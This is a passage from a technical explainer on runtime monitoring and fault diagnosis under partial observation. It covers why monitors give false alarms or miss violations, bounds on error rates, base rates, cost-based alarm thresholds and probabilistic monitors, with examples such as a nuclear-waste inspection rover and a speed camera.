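The timing of the secret can matter too. In one of Bollig's exercises, the secret event can happen only at the second step, and the readings are the same whether it happens or not. After the first step, the observer knows that the secret has not happened. From the second step on, the observer can't tell whether it has. The system is opaque, but it fails the stricter version of opacity that also forbids the observer to learn that the secret has not happened. Verdicts are still permanent even though the observer becomes less certain over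 time, because "has the secret happened by now?" is a new question at every step, and the answer for the first step remains true.

### When the verdict has a deadline

An alarm is useful only if it arrives while somebody can still act on it. Suppose an operator has to shut S₁ down within one step of a fault to prevent damage. The diagnoser described above detects every fault, but always two steps after it occurs. It has no missed violations when scored at the end of the run, but it misses every fault when scored at the deadline, because the operator has no alarm by then and lets the system keep running as if it were healthy. If the operator can wait two steps, the diagnoser misses none.

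A better algorithm would not remove these misses. Bollig proves that a diagnoser with a delay limit of D steps and no false alarms exists only if the system is diagnosable within D steps. If the system isn't, there are two runs with the same readings, one in which a fault occurred D steps ago and one in which no fault has occurred. The diagnoser's output depends only on the readings, so it must return the same answer for both runs. It either misses the fault at the deadline or raises a false alarm on the healthy run.

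For S₁ with a one-step deadline, this means a monitor can catch a fault in time only by raising an alarm while the signals are still routine. Since a fault may occur at step 1, a monitor that catches every fault would have to raise an alarm by step 2, and it would then also raise one in every healthy run. The monitor could withdraw the alarm if the next signal rules out the suspected fault, but by then the operator may have shut down a healthy system.

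In S₄ the number of misses depends on how long the warnings take. Suppose that in ten faulty runs the warning comes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40 steps after the fault.

| Deadline after the fault | Detected in time | Late, counted as missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 4 | 6 |
| 5 steps | 6 | 4 |
| 20 steps | 9 | 1 |
| None | 10 | 0 |

The monitor and the runs are the same in every row, so a miss rate for a monitor of this kind means little unless the deadline is reported with it. The rate also can't be computed from the monitor's readings alone. A warning in S₁ shows when the fault occurred, but a warning in S₄ doesn't, so identifying the late alarms requires a separate record of the faults.

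An operator who can't accept the late alarms in S₄ could treat a long series of routine signals as suspicious and stop the system without waiting for a warning. This would catch some faults earlier but also interrupt some healthy runs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common faults are and how quickly warnings usually follow them, and a candidate set contains neither figure.

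## How do false alarms and missed violations arise?

A correct monitor, whose candidate set always contains the actual run, never gives a wrong definite verdict. A false alarm or a missed violation therefore means that the set left out the actual run or that somebody treated an undecided verdict as definite. The set can leave out the actual run because the monitor treats an unseen event as one that didn't happen, confuses two events that look alike, receives a damaged record, or relies on a false assumption about the system.

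### Unseen events that count as absent

A system usually reports to its monitor by listing the statements that are true at each step. The standard monitor for rules in linear temporal logic treats every statement missing from the list as false, which is safe only if the list is complete.

In *Runtime Verification with Imperfect Information through Indistinguishability Relations*, Ferrando and Malvone give an example with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The rule requires the rover to reach a barrel at some point and find no cut at the next step. In the run, nothing happens at the first step, the rover reaches a barrel at the second, and it finds a cut at the third. The monitor can't recognise cuts, so it registers nothing at the third step, treats this as the absence of a cut, and returns compliance. A monitor with full information would still be undecided, because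 the rover might find an undamaged barrel later. If the rover never does, the monitor that returned compliance has missed a violation. The software that steers the rover might also act on the wrong verdict and move on from a leaking barrel.

Ferrando and Malvone's extended version of the same work, *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, gives a longer run in which the monitor can't identify types of radiation either.

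| Step | What happens | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Barrel 1, a cut, gamma radiation | Barrel 1 |
| 3 | Barrel 2, a cut, gamma radiation, return to base | Barrel 2, return to base |
| 4 | A cut | Nothing |
| 5 | A warning | A warning |

Under one rule, the rover must not return to base unless there is gamma radiation. At step 3 the standard monitor receives the return event but not the radiation event, so it raises a false alarm. Under another rule, the rover must at some point find a barrel without a cut and then go on to the next barrel. The monitor reports compliance at step 3, although both barrels had cuts.

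A monitor raises a false alarm if it does not observe an event that would have excused the behaviour, and it misses a violation if the unobserved event is one that the rule forbids. Unobserved gamma radiation can cause both errors. The radiation permits the return to base, but it also breaks a separate rule against gamma radiation at a barrel, and the standard monitor cannot detect that violation.

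### Look-alikes

Suppose a rover's monitor checks the rule that no barrel may have a cut. The rover doesn't always send enough detail for the monitor to tell a cut from a rust stain. For example, the monitor might receive "a mark on barrel 2" and have to record the mark as one or the other.

| What is on barrel 2 | The monitor reads every mark as a cut | The monitor reads every mark as a stain | The monitor allows for both |
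|---|---|---|---|
| A rust stain | False alarm | No alarm, correctly | Undecided |
| A cut | Violation, correctly | Missed violation | Undecided |

Under a different rule, the same misreading can cause a missed violation instead of a false alarm. If the rule requires the rover to find a cut at some point and give a warning at the next step, a monitor that reads stains as cuts may report compliance for a run in which the rover found only a stain. Under a rule against marks of any kind, the misreading causes no error, because the rule treats cuts and stains alike. The errors a monitor makes therefore depend on the rule as well as on which events it confuses.

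### Keeping "unknown" apart from "false"

Ferrando and Malvone change how designers build the standard monitor so that it no longer treats a missing statement as false. The construction has five steps.

1. The designer groups the statements that the monitor can't tell apart. For the rover, the groups are {cut, stain} and {alpha, beta, gamma}, and every other statement forms a group of its own. These groups describe the monitor's *visibility*.
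2. Each statement gets an explicit label, "true" or "false", at every step. A missing label can then mean "unknown".
3. Each group gets one label in place of its members' labels. The label is "true" if all the members are true and "false" if all are false. If the members differ, the group gets no label, as when a barrel has a cut but no stain.
4. The designer rewrites the rule to refer to the groups. "There is no cut" becomes "the group {cut, stain} has the label false".
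5. The designer builds three automata. The standard construction needs only two, one for the rule and one for its negation. With labels missing, a run may neither satisfy nor violate the rewritten rule, so a third automaton covers the prefixes that can still leave it undefined.

The verdict depends on which of the three endings remain possible.

| Endings still possible | Symbol | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
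| Satisfied | ⊤ | Compliance |
| Violated | ⊥ | Violation |
| Undefined | uu | Undecided for good |
| Satisfied or undefined | ?, not ⊥ | Undecided, and the monitor will never report a violation |
| Violated or undefined | ?, not ⊤ | Undecided, and the monitor will never report compliance |
| All three | ? | Undecided, with every ending open |

A run can end in satisfaction, violation or an undefined result, which gives eight combinations of endings that could remain possible after a prefix. Ferrando and Malvone rule out two of them, because at least one ending must remain possible, and a prefix that can still lead to both satisfaction and violation can also lead to an undefined result.

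They then prove two lemmas relating these verdicts to the actual run. If the new monitor returns ⊤, a monitor with full visibility would also return ⊤, and the same holds for ⊥. The proof relies on how labels are assigned. A group gets a label only if the label is correct for every member, so any statement the monitor treats as true or false is true or false in the actual run. The rewritten rule combines these statements with the same operators as the original, so a definite verdict on the rewritten rule is also correct for the original.

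The lemmas don't cover the other verdicts. Suppose the rule is "next *p*", the monitor can't distinguish *p* from *q*, and only *p* holds at the second step. The monitor returns uu, while a monitor that sees everything would return compliance. The two verdicts that exclude an ending are easy to misread, because they exclude it only "from the monitor's point of view". The monitor will never report that ending, but the run itself may still end that way.

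The table below shows how much the new construction achieves on the inspection run above. The full-sight verdicts come from applying each rule to the actual run, and the others are the results that Ferrando and Malvone report.

| Rule | Full sight | Standard monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At some point, a cut and then a warning | Compliance | Undecided | ?, not ⊥ |
| At some point, gamma radiation at a barrel and then a return to base | Compliance | Undecided | ?, not ⊥ |
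| At some point, a barrel without a cut and then the next barrel | Undecided | Compliance | ?, not ⊥ |
| Never a cut on a barrel | Violation | Undecided | ?, not ⊤ |
| Never gamma radiation at a barrel | Violation | Undecided | ?, not ⊤ |
| Never a return to base without gamma radiation | Undecided | Violation | ?, not ⊤ |

The standard monitor disagrees with a monitor that sees the whole run on all six rules. The new monitor avoids both wrong verdicts, but it reaches no definite verdict and leaves two real violations undecided. It gives the same answer, "?, not ⊤", for the rule against cuts, which the run has broken, and the rule about returning to base, which the run has kept so far. An operator who took that answer as a warning of a violation would be right about the first rule but wrong about the second. Ferrando and Malvone suggest the more cautious response of having the rover check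 again after an undecided verdict, perhaps by taking another picture.

They also ran a larger test with 10,000 random rules and 100 random traces, which makes a million checks. They repeated it with four ways of scoring which groups were most worth separating, since these monitors could spend a limited budget on telling some look-alikes apart. The monitors reached a definite verdict in about 45% of the checks under every scoring method. With the method that Ferrando and Malvone prefer, the results were:

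| Verdict | Share of the million checks |
|---|---|
| Compliance | 17.4% |
| Violation | 27.9% |
| ? | 48.1% |
| ?, not ⊥ | 2.9% |
| ?, not ⊤ | 2.1% |
| uu | 1.7% |

These figures measure how often the monitors reached a verdict, but not how many errors the new construction prevents, because Ferrando and Malvone didn't run a standard monitor on the same traces. Random rules and traces may also differ greatly from those of a real rover. In separate speed tests, the time to build a monitor grew exponentially with the size of the rule, while the time to check a trace grew linearly with its length. Both times stayed well under a second for rules with up to ten operators and traces of up to 1,000 events.

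The construction also discards some information. If the group {cut, stain} has no label, the barrel must have exactly one of the two marks, which violates a rule against marks of any kind. But the new monitor stays undecided, because it treats each statement separately as unknown and doesn't use the fact that one of them must be true.

### Lost, reordered and corrupted events

So far the monitor has received something at every step, even if it couldn't interpret all of it. But a faulty connection can lose events, reorder them or replace one with another. Each kind of damage can cause both false alarms and missed violations. Suppose the rover must give a warning at the step right after the first cut.

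| Damage | Actual run | The monitor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | cut, warning, move | cut, move | False alarm |
| Loss | cut, move, warning | cut, warning | Missed violation |
| Reordering | cut, warning, move | cut, move, warning | False alarm |
| Reordering | cut, move, warning | cut, warning, move | Missed violation |
| Corruption | cut, warning, move | cut, move, move | False alarm |
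| Corruption | cut, move, warning | cut, warning, warning | Missed violation |

In every row, the monitor has no way to detect the damage. If the rover numbers its events, the monitor can put them back in order and can detect a loss when it receives events 1 and 3 without 2. An error-detecting code can show that an event is corrupted without recovering the original. After a detected loss or corruption, the verdict here is undecided instead of wrong.

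Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, describe several other ways in which a record can become incomplete or vague:

- Programmers write log messages by hand and may give different events the same text, for example "open" both for opening a file and for opening a network connection.
- Programmers also assign severity levels to messages, often unreliably, so a monitor that reads only one level can miss events that matter to the rule.
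- A busy system may deliberately drop events once it has used up its budget for reporting them.
- A sensor may report 20 degrees with a margin of half a degree when the rule sets its limit at exactly 20.
- A confidential database may release only the sum of two values when the rule concerns each value separately.

Taleb and colleagues represent all such damage by a *proxy*, a component between the system and the monitor that replaces each event with the set of events it might have been. An event known to be lost becomes the set of all possible events. The monitor checks every run that these sets allow and returns every resulting verdict.

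Taleb and colleagues prove that the returned verdicts always include the correct one if the proxy is *world-preserving*, meaning that it passes on exactly one set for each event and never removes a possibility. Each set then contains the event itself, so the actual run stays in the candidate set. A proxy that deletes events without trace breaks this condition, and they leave restoring the guarantee to future work.

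The number of candidate runs can be enormous. In one test with 100,000 events, it had more than 8,600 digits. The monitor keeps a count of the candidates that lead to each of its internal states, rather than listing them all, and updates the counts when a new event arrives. Even so, according to the paper's table of results, the monitor processed events 2.4 to 34 times more slowly with the proxy than without it, although the text gives a range of 2 to 8.

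### What a coarse model of the damage costs

A designer who isn't sure what the damage looks like can keep the proxy world-preserving by making the sets larger, but this adds candidates that could never have occurred. Suppose a monitor for a media player can't tell "stop" from "pause". In a precise model, exactly one of the two happened. A coarser model treats each as unknown, so it also includes the cases where both happened or neither did. Ferrando and Malvone's construction loses information about cuts and stains in the same way.

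Taleb and colleagues compared precise and coarse models in three tests. The first merged two abstract events, the second added a two-degree error to temperature readings, and the third merged "stop" and "pause". The table shows how the candidate runs divided among the verdicts.

| Test | Correct verdict | Precise model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstract events | Violation | All violation | 98.9% undecided, 1.1% violation, 0.004% compliance |
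| Temperature | Violation | All violation | 98.3% violation, 1.7% undecided |
| Media player | Undecided | Half undecided, half violation | Nearly all violation, about one in 1.7 million undecided |

These shares follow from the counts that Taleb and colleagues tabulate and differ somewhat from the percentages in their text. In the first two tests, the coarse model turned a definite verdict into an uncertain one. In the media player test, neither model could reach a definite verdict, but the coarse model made the wrong answer look almost certain.

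With the coarse model, the monitor still lists the correct verdict, because the actual run remains among the candidates. An error arises only if someone picks the verdict with the largest share of candidates. Every candidate counts equally toward these shares, even if it is unlikely or impossible, so the shares depend on how the designer describes the damage as well as on what the system did.

### False assumptions about the system

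A monitor is more decisive when it has fewer candidate runs to consider. In the assumption-based runtime verification of Cimatti and colleagues, the monitor removes every run that a model of the system rules out. If the model is accurate, this settles cases that would otherwise stay undecided, and can do so early.

One test uses a model of a factory in which a belt carries bottles past positions 0, 1 and 2. Whenever the belt stands still with a bottle at position 2, the bottle must contain both a red and a green ingredient. An ordinary monitor has to wait until the bottle reaches position 2, but a monitor with the model can report a violation soon after a fault at position 0, because no run in the model corrects the fault before position 2.

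The early report is reliable only if the model is accurate. Suppose a worker notices the fault and adds the missing ingredient by hand at position 1. The bottle arrives full, so the alarm was false. If sensors detect both ingredients at position 2, the observations no longer fit any run in the model, and the monitor changes its verdict to "out of model", but the operator may already have stopped the belt.

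A monitor may also fail to detect that one of its assumptions is false. Cimatti and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with the rule "*p* until *q*" and the assumption that exactly one of *p* and *q* holds at every step. Suppose *p* means that a red lamp is on, *q* means that a green lamp is on, and the monitor can see only the red lamp. When the red lamp goes out after two steps, the monitor infers that the green lamp has come on and reports that the run complies with the rule. If the green bulb has failed, both lamps are dark and the monitor has missed a violation. It doesn't return "out of model" because its observations fit a run in the model in which the green lamp works. If it could see both lamps, it would detect that the assumption was false. If the rule were instead that the green lamp must never come on, the same inference would produce a false alarm.

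Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, uses the term "assumptions" because real systems may behave differently from their models. Tian cites experiments by Bauer and colleagues in which 44% of the rules were not monitorable. A suitable assumption makes some of these rules monitorable, but the monitor may no longer be lightweight, since monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, the exhaustive analysis of everything a model can do.

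Cimatti and colleagues tested their tool on 55 common rule patterns that other researchers had collected from more than 500 specifications. The tool built a working monitor for every pattern, with and without assumptions, and the team compared the monitors on 500 random traces of 50 steps each. The tests show that the method can handle the kinds of rules engineers write. The number of errors in practice depends on how often a real system departs from its model, which the tests didn't measure.

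### Undecided cases forced into yes or no

Suppose 100 cars pass the ring-road camera, 70 at 60 mph, 25 at 70 mph and 5 at 80 mph. The camera reports the 5 cars at 80 mph as violations and leaves the other 95 undecided. The traffic office could handle those 95 in several ways.

| What the office does with an undecided car | False alarms | Missed violations | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the driver | 0 | 25 | 0 |
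| Fines the driver | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | About 35 | About 12 | 0 |
| Leaves the case open | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The camera's readings are the same in every row, so all the errors come from the office's policy. Someone who knew only about the 70 false alarms might try to repair the camera, although it was working as designed. The opposite policy, clearing every undecided driver, can make the same camera look reliable because no one is fined unfairly.

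The office could also use the share of candidates that comply, as in the tests on degraded traces. The reading "70 or less" has two candidates, 60 and 70, so the share is one half. But 70 of the 95 cars that produce this reading comply, or about 74%. The two figures differ because the candidate set doesn't show how common each speed is.

For runs that end in uu, Ferrando and Malvone propose as future work to put a probability distribution on each group of look-alikes and report the probability that the run satisfies or violates the rule. For the rover, this would require estimating how often a mark on a barrel is a cut rather than rust. The estimate could help an operator decide which barrels to inspect first. But if the operator treats every mark as a cut once the probability passes some threshold, some alarms will be for rust, and with a higher threshold, some cuts will go unreported.

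## How are error rates calculated, and where should the alarm threshold lie?

A candidate set lists the runs that may have happened, but it doesn't show how common each one is. A designer who knows or assumes those frequencies can calculate how often a monitor will err and how strong the evidence must be to justify an alarm.

The calculation uses three rates defined for a monitor with only two outputs, alarm and no alarm, so somebody must first decide how to treat undecided runs.

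- The *false positive rate* is the share of complying runs that trigger an alarm.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of violating runs that trigger no alarm.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real violations.

The false positive rate is the share of complying runs that raise an alarm, so a rate of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of alarms are false.

The ring-road camera can detect only whether a car is going over 70 mph. Suppose 90% of cars drive at 60 mph, 8% at 70 and 2% at 80. Of 1,000 cars, 900 keep to the 60 mph limit and 100 break it. The camera catches the 20 cars going 80 and leaves the other 980 undecided.

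| What the office does with undecided cars | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Flags them | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin for each | About 50% | About 40% | About 12% |

### The limit set by the observations

The two error rates add up to 0.8 in the first row of the table, 1 in the second and about 0.9 in the third. No policy can bring the sum below 0.8.

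Let A be the set of observations that trigger an alarm. Let V(A) be the probability that a violating run produces an observation in A, and C(A) the probability that a complying run does.

1. The false positive rate is C(A).
2. The false negative rate is 1 − V(A).
3. Their sum is therefore 1 − (V(A) − C(A)).

The sum is smallest when V(A) − C(A) is largest. The largest value that this difference can reach, over all possible sets A, is the *total variation distance* between what violating runs look like and what complying runs look like. If d is this distance, every alarm rule satisfies

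false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − d.

The distance is 0 if violating and complying runs produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they have no observation in common. Randomizing the verdict doesn't overcome the limit, because a random policy only averages the results of fixed ones. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) uses the same step to prove that monitors can make both error rates arbitrarily small only if the distance is 1.

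A monitor minimizes the sum of its false positive and false negative rates if it raises an alarm for exactly those observations that are more probable in a violating run than in a complying one. This minimum equals the overlap between the two distributions of observations, which a designer can calculate by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each observation and adding these up.

| Observation | Probability if the car complies | Probability if the car is speeding | Smaller of the two |
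|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or less | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Over 70 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The overlap is 0.8, so d is 0.2. The limit depends on how drivers speed, not on how many do. If half of the speeding drivers drove at 80, the limit would fall to 0.5 with the same camera.

### Adding a noisy timer

Suppose the office adds a timer that measures how long each car takes to pass. The timer fires for 90% of cars at 70 and 5% of cars at 60. The office still flags every car that the camera reads as over 70, and also flags an undecided car if the timer fires.

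The timer catches 72 of the 80 cars at 70 and misses 8, so the false negative rate falls from 80% to 8%. It also flags 45 of the 900 cars at 60, a false positive rate of 5%. The office raises 137 alarms, 20 from the camera alone and 117 from the timer. Of these, 92 are correct, so precision is about 67%.

| Observation | Probability if the car complies | Probability if the car is speeding | Smaller of the two |
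|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or less, timer silent | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 70 or less, timer fires | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Over 70 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The limit is now 0.13, and the office's rule reaches it. The timer has removed most of the overlap, but it can't settle any individual case because cars at either speed can set it off. The candidate set remains {60, 70} whether or not the timer fires, so a correct monitor would still return indifference. An alarm from the timer indicates only what is likely, and some of these alarms will be false.

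### How common violations are

The share of runs that violate the rule is the *base rate*. It has no effect on the false positive rate or the false negative rate as long as speeding drivers divide between 70 and 80 mph in the same proportions, but it has a large effect on precision. If b is the base rate, then

precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR],

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The table applies the formula to 100,000 cars that pass the camera and timer.

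| Share of cars speeding | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,200 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 920 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The equipment is equally accurate in every row. A manufacturer could test it on a track where half the cars were speeding and truthfully report a precision of 95%, but on a road where few drivers speed, most of its alarms would still be false.

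### What each mistake costs

The sum of the error rates gives false positive and false negative rates equal weight, but an operator usually cares more about one kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a run violates the rule, given what the monitor observed. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed violation, and suppose correct decisions cause no loss.

- Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)F, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*.
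- Staying silent has an expected cost of *p*M.

The alarm is cheaper if *p*M > (1 − *p*)F, which rearranges to

*p* > F / (F + M).

The alarm threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 10% if a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

For the camera and timer, *p* takes only three values.

| Observation | Cars per 1,000 | Of these, speeding | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
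| 70 or less, timer fires | 117 | 72 | 62% |
| 70 or less, timer silent | 863 | 8 | 0.9% |

The office should act on the timer if a missed violation is between about 0.63 and 107 times as bad as a wrongful fine, which includes the case where the two are equally bad. If a wrongful fine is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 80%, and the office should ignore the timer and fine only the cars that the camera reads as over 70. If a missed violation is 200 times as bad as a wrongful fine, the threshold is about 0.5%, and the office should flag every car.

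This choice also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of drivers speed, *p* is about 13% for an undecided car that sets off the timer, so the office should ignore that car if a false alarm and a missed speeder are equally bad.

The policy with the smallest expected loss may not have the smallest error sum. Without the timer, an undecided car is speeding with a probability of about 8%. If a missed violation counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is below 5%, so the office should flag every car. With each false alarm counted as a loss of 1, flagging every car gives a loss of 900 per 1,000 cars, while passing the undecided cars gives 1,600. But flagging every car also raises the error sum from 0.8 to 1. An operator who wanted only to minimise the error sum would set the threshold at the base rate, and so raise an alarm whenever the observation made a violation more likely.

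An operator may also be able to investigate an undecided case. Suppose that each kind of error carries a loss of 10, and that an investigation carries a loss of 2 and always reveals the truth. Investigating then has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between 20% and 80%, a range that includes the cars that set off the timer. The operator therefore has two thresholds, with an undecided zone between them.

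### Many checks in one run

Error rates per check can be misleading for a long run. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks err independently, the probability that a complying run passes 20 checks without an alarm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The false positive rate per run is therefore about 64%. To keep the rate per run at 5%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.26%.

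The false positive rate per run depends on whether errors on different laps are independent. If the shape of a particular car sets off the timer by mistake, it will probably do so on every lap. In the extreme case, where the same 5% of cars always set it off and the others never do, the false positive rate per run stays at 5% however many laps there are.

Repeated checks can reduce missed violations. If a violation lasts for three checks, and each has an independent 8% chance of missing it, all three miss it in about one of every 2,000 such runs. Repeated checks don't help detect a violation that happens at a single moment.

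### Updating a belief from step to step

So far the probability of a violation has come from a single observation. In a system that changes over time, the monitor has to combine a series of observations with a model of how the system moves between states. A common choice is the *hidden Markov model*, in which the states can't be observed directly. It gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state and the probability of each observation in each state.

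The monitor keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for every state. At each step it carries out three operations:

1. It spreads the probability of each state over the states that can follow.
2. It multiplies each result by the probability that the new state produces the observation it has just received.
3. It divides everything by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

This resembles the belief set in fault diagnosis, with a probability attached to each member. Bollig's system S₄ emits routine signals until some time after a fault, and then warnings forever. Its operator can use the probabilities, but not the set alone, to judge whether a long wait for a warning is cause for concern.

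Suppose a healthy system has a 1% chance of developing a fault at each step, and a faulty one has a fixed chance of starting to emit warnings at each later step. The table shows the probability of a hidden fault if every signal so far has been routine.

| Routine signals so far | Warning has a 50% chance per step | Warning has a 5% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 7.8% |
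| 50 | 2.0% | 17.9% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 19.7% |

During a long series of routine signals, the probability of a fault levels off at 2% if warnings are quick and at 20% if they are slow. In both cases, the limit is the chance of a fault per step divided by the chance of a warning per step. Such a series is therefore weak evidence of a fault, because a faulty system would probably have given a warning by then.

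Under the cost rule, an operator with quick warnings should stop the system during routine signals only if a missed fault costs more than 49 times as much as a needless stop. With slow warnings, a missed fault must cost more than four times as much. An operator with slow warnings and a threshold of 10% would stop every system that reached its fifteenth routine signal, and about 90% of the systems stopped would be healthy.

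The operator could also wait for another signal, which would take longer but might resolve the uncertainty. *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* treats monitoring as a problem of making decisions over time with partial information. Finding the best policy takes too much computation, so the researchers simulate many possible futures and accept a policy that may not be optimal. They tested their monitor in simulation and on a mobile robot.

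Some monitors save computation by keeping only the most likely explanation. In the example above, "healthy" is the most likely state after every routine signal, so such a monitor would treat the risk as zero even when it was close to 20%. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) criticizes an earlier method for this problem. That method estimated the most likely sequence of states instead of a probability for each current state, and the paper notes that its risk estimates are not conservative.

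### Estimating what happened in a gap

Stoller's group at Stony Brook University applied hidden Markov models to monitors that skip some events to save computing time. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) starts with the rule that every *a* must eventually be followed by *c*. A record that reads *a*, *b*, *c* three times appears to satisfy this rule. But if the record has gaps, another *a* may have occurred after the last *c*, so the paper calculates the probability that the full run satisfies the rule.

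Their algorithm tracks the hidden state of the system together with the state of an automaton for the rule, and updates both when an event arrives. At a gap, it has no observation to compare with the model, so it spreads the automaton's probability over all the events the system could have produced. If it doesn't know how many events are missing, it averages over the possible gap lengths.

One of their illustrations is a Mars rover that receives a command and dispatches it to an instrument. With probability 0.93, the next event is an outcome, which is a success 97% of the time and a failure 3% of the time. If the monitor sees the command and the dispatch but misses the event after them, the hidden event was:

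- a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%;
- a failure with probability 0.93 × 0.03, or about 3%;
- not an outcome at all with probability 7%.

In this model, if the next visible event is a new command, the hidden event must have been an outcome. The probability that it was a success rises to 97%.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated records of a rover mission. Each record had 200 commands, and about half of the records contained violations. They learned a six-state model from half of the records and hid 47% of the events in the other half. To compare the estimated probabilities with what had happened, they grouped the test cases by estimate and checked, for example, whether about 70% of the cases with an estimate near 70% satisfied the rule. The average discrepancy was 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.3135 when they ignored the gaps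 and checked the rule on the visible events alone.

This test measures *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, because an operator with a threshold of 10% will make poor decisions if cases with a stated probability of 10% turn out to be violations half the time. But calibration doesn't guarantee low error rates. If half of all runs contain a violation, a monitor that reports 50% for every run is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which runs contain one.

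The test was also easier than real monitoring because the researchers used the original, complete records to work out which command each gap belonged to, whereas a real monitor would have to guess. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), which describes the same framework, reports that the algorithm becomes slow over long sequences of gaps because it repeatedly multiplies large tables of probabilities.

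### When more observations drive both errors towards zero

Thorsley and Teneketzis, in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems* (2005), replace the fixed limit on detection time, which S₄ cannot meet, with two weaker, probabilistic requirements. Under one of them, *A-diagnosability*, the probability that the observer is still uncertain about a fault must approach zero as time passes. With a 50% chance of a warning at each step, S₄ meets this requirement because the probability that a fault stays hidden halves with every step, falling to about 1 in 1,000 after ten.

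A system is *AA-diagnosable* if the observer will almost always reach any required level of confidence short of certainty. Suppose a machine is either healthy or faulty from the start and gives a high or a low reading at each step. Readings are high 40% of the time for a healthy machine and 60% of the time for a faulty one. No series of readings rules out either condition, so a monitor that uses only candidate sets would remain undecided forever. A monitor that follows the majority of the readings is wrong 40% of the time after one reading, about 15% after 25 readings and about 2% after 101.

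Sistla, Žefran and Feng (2011) describe a monitor's performance by its *acceptance accuracy*, the probability that it accepts a complying run, and its *rejection accuracy*, the probability that it rejects a violating one. These equal 1 minus the false positive rate and 1 minus the false negative rate, respectively. They call a system *monitorable* if monitors can bring both accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. For rules in temporal logic, the term instead concerns definite verdicts.

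Kiefer and Sistla show that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a finite hidden Markov model is monitorable in this probabilistic sense. This corrects a claim in the 2011 work that the question was undecidable. The test is whether violating and complying runs, observed forever, have a total variation distance of 1.

More observations don't always help. In one of their examples, two systems each emit *a* for a while and then *b* forever, differing only in the probability of switching to *b* at each step. Signals after the first *b* don't help distinguish the systems. If the switching probability is one half in one system and one third in the other, the error rates add up to at least about 0.81, however long the monitor watches.

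For systems that can be told apart, Kiefer and Sistla construct two monitors. Both use the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observed signals under compliance divided by their probability under violation. One monitor reads a fixed number of signals and then reports compliance or violation, whichever makes those signals more probable. No other monitor that reads the same signals has a smaller error sum. Both of its error rates shrink exponentially as it reads more signals, but the number it needs grows quickly as the two kinds of run become more similar. In the example of the high and low readings, halving the difference between the machines would require about four times as many readings for the same accuracy.

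The other monitor has no fixed end and raises an alarm as soon as the likelihood ratio falls to a chosen level, say 5%. It catches every violating run with probability 1, and its false positive rate over the whole run is at most 5%, even if the run never ends. This limit holds because each series of signals that triggers the alarm is at most 5% as probable under compliance as under violation. Under violation, the probabilities of all these series add up to at most 1, so under compliance they add up to at most 5%.

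This avoids the accumulation of errors described earlier, in which 20 separate checks turned a false positive rate of 5% into 64%, because the monitor combines the evidence from all readings instead of judging each one separately. In the example with high and low readings, it would raise an alarm once it had received eight more high readings than low ones. A faulty machine would trigger the alarm after 40 readings on average, and a healthy one would trigger it in about 4% of cases.

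### When nobody knows the probabilities exactly

All of these calculations need a model of the system. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a problem for monitors that have no such model but still report the probability that a rule holds. That probability is defined only if the system was drawn at random from a set of possible systems with known frequencies, but engineers design systems rather than draw them at random.

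A monitor's model can give each transition probability a range instead of a single value. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn such ranges from simulated runs. Their monitor estimates the risk that the system will break a safety rule within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold. To be cautious, it reports the highest risk under any model within the ranges.

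In the smallest example, the system moves from its starting state to a safe state with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to an unsafe one with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The two states look the same to the monitor, so after the move the risk could be anything from 10% to 30%. The monitor reports 30%, so with a threshold of 20% it would raise an alarm that might be unnecessary.

Skurka and colleagues compare each monitor with an *ideal monitor*, which has the true probabilities but receives only the same observations. It reports the average risk over all the runs that could have produced those observations. It still makes errors because the observations don't reveal the true state, and more training data wouldn't remove these errors. A monitor is *cautious* if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor. Skurka and colleagues prove that their monitor is cautious as long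 as the true probabilities lie within its ranges. This condition is similar to the one for a correct monitor, but it requires the true model, rather than the actual run, to be among the candidates.

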